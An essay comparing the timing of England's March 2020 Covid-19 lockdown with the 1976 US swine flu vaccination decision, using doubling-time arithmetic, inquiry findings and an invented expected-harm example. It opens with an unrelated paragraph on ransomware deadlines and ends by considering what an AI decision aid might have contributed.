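Some opponents invent the deadline. Suppose a criminal gang locks a hospital's files and threatens to double the ransom after 72 hours. The gang chose that deadline to keep the hospital from finding an alternative to paying, and can change it at any time, so asking for more time is worth trying. A hospital that has a separate copy of its files and has practised restoring them may be able to ignore the deadline, unless the gang has also stolen patients' records and threatens to publish them.

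## England's lockdown in 2020 and the US swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In March 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate everyone in the country against a flu pandemic that never came. In March 2020 the British government ordered people to stay at home only when Covid-19 was already spreading fast. Critics said the US government acted too soon and the British government too late, but they were judging with knowledge of the outcomes that neither government had when it decided.

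### What ministers knew before the lockdown

Britain confirmed its first Covid-19 cases at the end of January 2020. Ministers relied on SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which Chris Whitty chaired with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. The modeller Graham Medley testified that scientists first warned in February that hospitals could be overwhelmed (openDemocracy, *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*). Matt Hancock, the health secretary, later said that on 28 January scientific advice was already making it difficult to push for testing people without symptoms (Medical Xpress, 2021).

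At first the government wanted only to slow the epidemic so that hospitals could cope. On 12 March it asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for a week. The next day SAGE agreed unanimously that suppressing the virus completely would lead to a second peak once the restrictions ended. This was a serious argument against suppression while there was no vaccine to wait for. The advisers differed more over timing. Whitty gave more weight to the harm restrictions would do, especially to poorer people, and Vallance gave more weight to acting quickly.

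But by 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as advisers had estimated, and that slowing the virus might not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. On 16 March modellers at Imperial College London published an estimate that slowing the virus could still lead to about 250,000 deaths. The same day, the government asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms, but neither was compulsory. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and on 23 March the government ordered people to stay at home.

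### Why a week mattered

If cases double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. On 16 March SAGE thought that cases were doubling every five or six days. A week later it estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three or four days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 16 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 8 times |
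| 5 days | 2.6 times | 5.3 times |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 4 times |

The last column matters because people who need hospital treatment usually arrive about twelve days after catching the virus, so today's admissions reflect earlier infections.

Suppose hospitals can admit eight times as many patients a day as they do now, and a lockdown would immediately stop infections from growing. If cases double every six days, admissions will reach the limit after three doublings, or 18 days. Patients are admitted 12 days after infection, so the lockdown must start within six days. If cases double every three days, admissions will reach the limit in nine days, and the lockdown needed to start three days ago. Ministers who believed the slower figure when the faster one was true would think they had six days left after the deadline had already passed.

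The same lag made it hard to judge the measures of 16 March, because hospital admissions would not show their effect clearly until about 28 March. If the measures had failed completely and cases were doubling every three days, 16 times as many people would have been catching the virus by then. The government could not safely wait that long, so it ordered the lockdown without knowing whether the milder measures were enough. If it had tried them when there were fewer cases, there would at least have been time to find out, argues Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*. (Heather Hallett, a former judge, chaired the Inquiry.)

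Researchers still disagree about how well the measures that preceded England's lockdown were working. The statistician Simon Wood later inferred from the dates of deaths that infections were probably falling before 23 March, when the lockdown was announced. Other modellers found that only the lockdown made the epidemic shrink.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

After hearing oral evidence on these decisions from 166 witnesses, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK's four governments had done "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It accepted that they had to impose a lockdown on 23 March, but thought their delay had left them no choice. Earlier, lighter restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. None of the governments had a plan for when or how to end it.

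Newspapers most often repeated the finding that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues at Imperial. Knock and colleagues fitted a model to records of deaths, hospital patients and antibody tests to estimate how fast the virus was spreading on each date, then ran it again with earlier restrictions. In the second run, deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented as few as about 10,000 deaths or as many as about 33,000.

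Doubling every three days would suggest a reduction of about 80%, because only a fifth as many people would have had the virus when the restrictions began. The model's reduction was smaller, about 48%, probably because travellers kept bringing the virus in, people were already changing their behaviour, and outbreaks continued inside hospitals and care homes during the lockdown. Felix's *How not to respond to a pandemic part two* recounts Ferguson telling MPs in 2020 that acting a week earlier could have halved the death toll.

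In February 2026 the UK's statistics regulator criticised how the Inquiry had presented the number. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the reduction by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator also checked with Ferguson which measures the model had moved. The summary described a lockdown on or just after 16 March, but the model had also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier, to 9 March.

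The estimate of 23,000 deaths prevented therefore depends on ministers acting on 9 March, when they did not yet know how many cases their advisers had missed. If they had done nothing that day and ordered a lockdown on the 16th, they would probably have prevented fewer than 23,000 deaths, because the virus would have spread faster in the week between.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He replied that the main report used more cautious words, and that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence, not on one model.

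### Objections to an earlier lockdown

Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Connah concedes part of this in a letter. UnHerd (2025) went further and called the 48% reduction "simply not credible". It cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

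These results are a good reason to doubt that lockdowns always save many lives, but they do not directly test the English estimate. An average over many countries includes lockdowns that came too late to help much and lockdowns in places where people had already stopped meeting. Governments with worse outbreaks may also have acted sooner, which would make early action look less useful than it was.

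Spiked's *Locking down sooner was not the answer* (2021) argues that an earlier lockdown would mostly have postponed deaths. Czechia locked down firmly, avoided almost all deaths in the first wave, and then had a huge second wave. In England, however, antibody surveys in summer 2020 suggested that only about 6% of adults had caught the virus. Halving the first wave would have left roughly three more people in every hundred without immunity, which is probably too few to make the second wave much larger. But the estimate stops at 1 July, so it cannot show how many of the people saved would have survived the winter.

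The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse agrees with the Inquiry that Britain could have avoided lockdowns, but thinks the debate about dates is misguided. In allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, he argues that governments were choosing among different ways to protect people, not between harsher restrictions and more deaths. On this view, asking whether to lock down on 16 or 23 March leaves out the better options.

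### The same delay in autumn

By September 2020 advisers had far better data, and SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider immediately. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, took weeks to decide, then announced three tiers of local restrictions on 12 October. Fortune (2020) reported that English hospitals had 3,451 Covid patients on 11 October, 354 more than on the day the first lockdown began. Admissions had been rising faster in March, however. Whitty was "not confident" that the tiers would be enough. Johnson said a national lockdown would do great harm to the economy. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened it or made it unnecessary.

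A lack of information explains this delay less well than the one in March. Ministers disagreed about how much economic harm to accept, and more data would not have settled that disagreement. The devolved governments faced similar choices. Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten its restrictions but waited until 23 October to begin a two-week lockdown. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week before reimposing them, and Hallett links that week to a 25% increase in cases.

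In its response of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the Inquiry's 19 recommendations. In a long emergency, one Cabinet committee will by default set strategy and another will run operations, while a central taskforce brings together advice and data. The government will review the Civil Contingencies Act, its main emergency law. It declined to make assessments of children's rights compulsory, and it will decide on sunset clauses case by case. Most of these changes concern who meets and who advises them. They could help in another period like February 2020, when nobody was acting urgently, but they would not stop a committee from putting off an unwelcome decision.

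### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response from its files and from interviews with the people involved.

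Experts had reasons to worry. They believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many also thought pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, and the last one had been in 1968.

By 10 March 1976 the army had found 13 men sick with swine flu and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. But researchers had looked for it in the rest of New Jersey, at other camps and abroad, and found no other spread between people. An advisory committee met at the CDC that day. Vaccine makers, who grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs, needed to know within about two weeks whether to buy more eggs. Most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not mention these figures at the meeting. They told them to Neustadt and Fineberg two years later.

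Officials expressed less uncertainty as the advice moved up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and described the choice as "go or no go". Two days after Sencer finished it, David Mathews, the secretary of health, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that spread and severity were separate questions. If each had a 2% chance of matching 1918, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. Even at 20% each, it would be 1 in 25.

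President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly and met a group of them on 24 March. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and, after a long silence, offered to wait next door for anyone who wanted to raise doubts in private, but nobody came. One of the experts later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. That afternoon Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

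### Making the vaccine without using it

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had asked on 10 March at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. One of Ford's aides also asked about ordering the vaccine immediately and deciding later how to distribute it, but another, the deputy budget director Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to make two separate decisions.

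There was good reason to decide separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, because the two decisions had different deadlines. The egg supply forced a decision about manufacture in March. Vaccinations could not start before July and did not start until October. The government could therefore have ordered the vaccine in March and decided in September whether to use it, after watching the flu season in the southern hemisphere.

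An invented calculation shows what that option might have been worth. Suppose vaccinating everyone does 1 point of harm through side effects and disruption, and fully prevents a pandemic's harm. If a pandemic arrives while the vaccine is still in storage, it does 20 points of harm. The action threshold is then 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Suppose also that a coming pandemic has a 70% chance of being detected somewhere by September, in time to vaccinate.

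| Chance of a pandemic in March | Chance after a quiet summer | Best choice after a quiet summer | Expected harm if everyone is vaccinated regardless | Expected harm if the decision waits until September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | Store | 1 point | 0.13 points |
| 10% | 3.2% | Store | 1 point | 0.67 points |
| 20% | 7.0% | Vaccinate | 1 point | 1 point |

Waiting is never worse in this example, because the vaccine is not ready before September anyway. It is much better at a probability of 2% and makes no difference at 20%. The committee members' private estimates covered that range, so sharing them would have been useful.

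Sencer's staff had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. Air travel could spread flu across the country in weeks, while vaccination would take two or three months and immunity another two weeks to develop. The later record partly supports them. The programme reached about 40 million people in 11 weeks, and at that rate would have needed about nine months to reach 150 million. But people would surely have come forward faster during a real outbreak, and one state health commissioner thought six weeks would be enough. Neustadt and Fineberg also noticed that the staff study assumed clinics would close on Sundays and did not consider training volunteers in advance.

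However, this is an objection to storing the vaccine until people fall ill. Officials who accepted it could still have waited until the vaccine was ready to decide whether to start vaccinating, instead of deciding in March.

Alexander wrote to Sencer in April to recommend waiting unless the virus appeared again. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, also argued for storing the doses and training local volunteers to give them quickly. By then no one had found the virus anywhere else. But state officials said their plans had gone too far to change, and most of the advisers voted to continue. Britain, meanwhile, had planned to vaccinate only people at high risk and keep a small stockpile.

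### Forty million vaccinations

The US swine flu vaccination programme began on 1 October 1976, later than planned. Trials had shown that single doses either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress passed a law to deal with claims.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The CDC had also built an unusually good system for tracking illness, and in late autumn doctors began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome in recently vaccinated people. In this disease the immune system attacks the nerves, often causing paralysis and sometimes death. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

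Later studies put the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million. In a severe pandemic, almost anyone would accept that risk. With no swine flu to prevent, even a rare harm outweighed the benefit. In 2021, by contrast, US officials resumed use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding a rare side effect, because Covid-19 was still spreading.

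The suspension also stopped vaccination against another flu strain, A/Victoria, because the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. When A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, Joseph Califano, the new secretary of health, had been in office for less than two weeks. After much debate, he released the combined vaccine for people at high risk.

### The two decisions compared

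| | England, March 2020 | United States, March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | The virus spreads further every day. | Before Ford's decision, no vaccine by autumn. Afterwards, vaccination for everyone unless somebody stops it. |
| Value of waiting for information | Small, because hospital figures would arrive too late. | None for manufacture, but possibly large for vaccination. |
| What nobody could undo | Infections during the delay, and schooling lost during the lockdown. | Vaccinations already given. The government could still use stored doses later. |
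| Recorded dissent | SAGE's minutes gave an agreed view, and the public could not read them for weeks. | Committee members kept their odds to themselves. Alexander's written objection came after the announcement. |
| Triggers | None planned for starting or ending a lockdown. | None for storing the vaccine instead of using it. |

In both countries, officials took agreement among scientists as a sign that the question was settled. Hancock was reluctant to challenge the consensus, and Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that when scientists were unanimous, "you'd better go with it". Outsiders in Britain could do little to test the agreement, because the government did not publish *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the record of the 13 March meeting, until 29 May. Outsiders in the United States could test it, but doing so was unpleasant. When Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the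 first samples to the CDC, criticised the plan on television, a senior colleague who agreed with much of the criticism still told Goldfield to "close ranks".

### What a decision aid could have added

On 13 March 2020 an AI assistant could have worked out the last safe moment to act for every doubling time from three days to six. It would have found that the choice between acting at once and waiting a week depended on the doubling time, and that daily intensive-care admissions were among the quickest ways to check it. It could also have told ministers that they would wait nearly two weeks for evidence about any new measure. They would then have known on 16 March that they needed a second measure ready before they could judge the first, and they could have started to plan how to end it.

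The most useful aid in 1976 would have been to ask each committee member to write down two probabilities, one for spread and one for severity, and to attach the answers to every later memo. Mathews could still have told the budget director that the virus would kill a million people, but the director would have had figures to compare with the claim. An assistant that listed each decision's deadline separately would also have shown that only the egg order was due in March.

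No assistant could have supplied the missing facts. In early March 2020 Britain was testing too few people to know how fast the virus was spreading. In 1976 no laboratory could measure how deadly the new flu would be, and the field trials were far too small to detect the nerve disease. A trial of 5,000 volunteers has only about a 5% chance of including even one case if the risk is one in 100,000.

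An aid would probably have helped least in October 2020, when ministers had the numbers but disagreed about what to give up. Medical Xpress reported that Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, wanted governments to stop "following the science" and instead discuss "what best to do when the problem is urgent but certainty eludes us". An assistant can prepare that discussion, but ministers still have to make the decision.

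Officials also think about how a decision will look if it goes wrong. In 1976 a colleague warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would hear that the government "did nothing". Sencer could have answered that charge more easily with a published rule, agreed in March, for when to release the stored vaccine.
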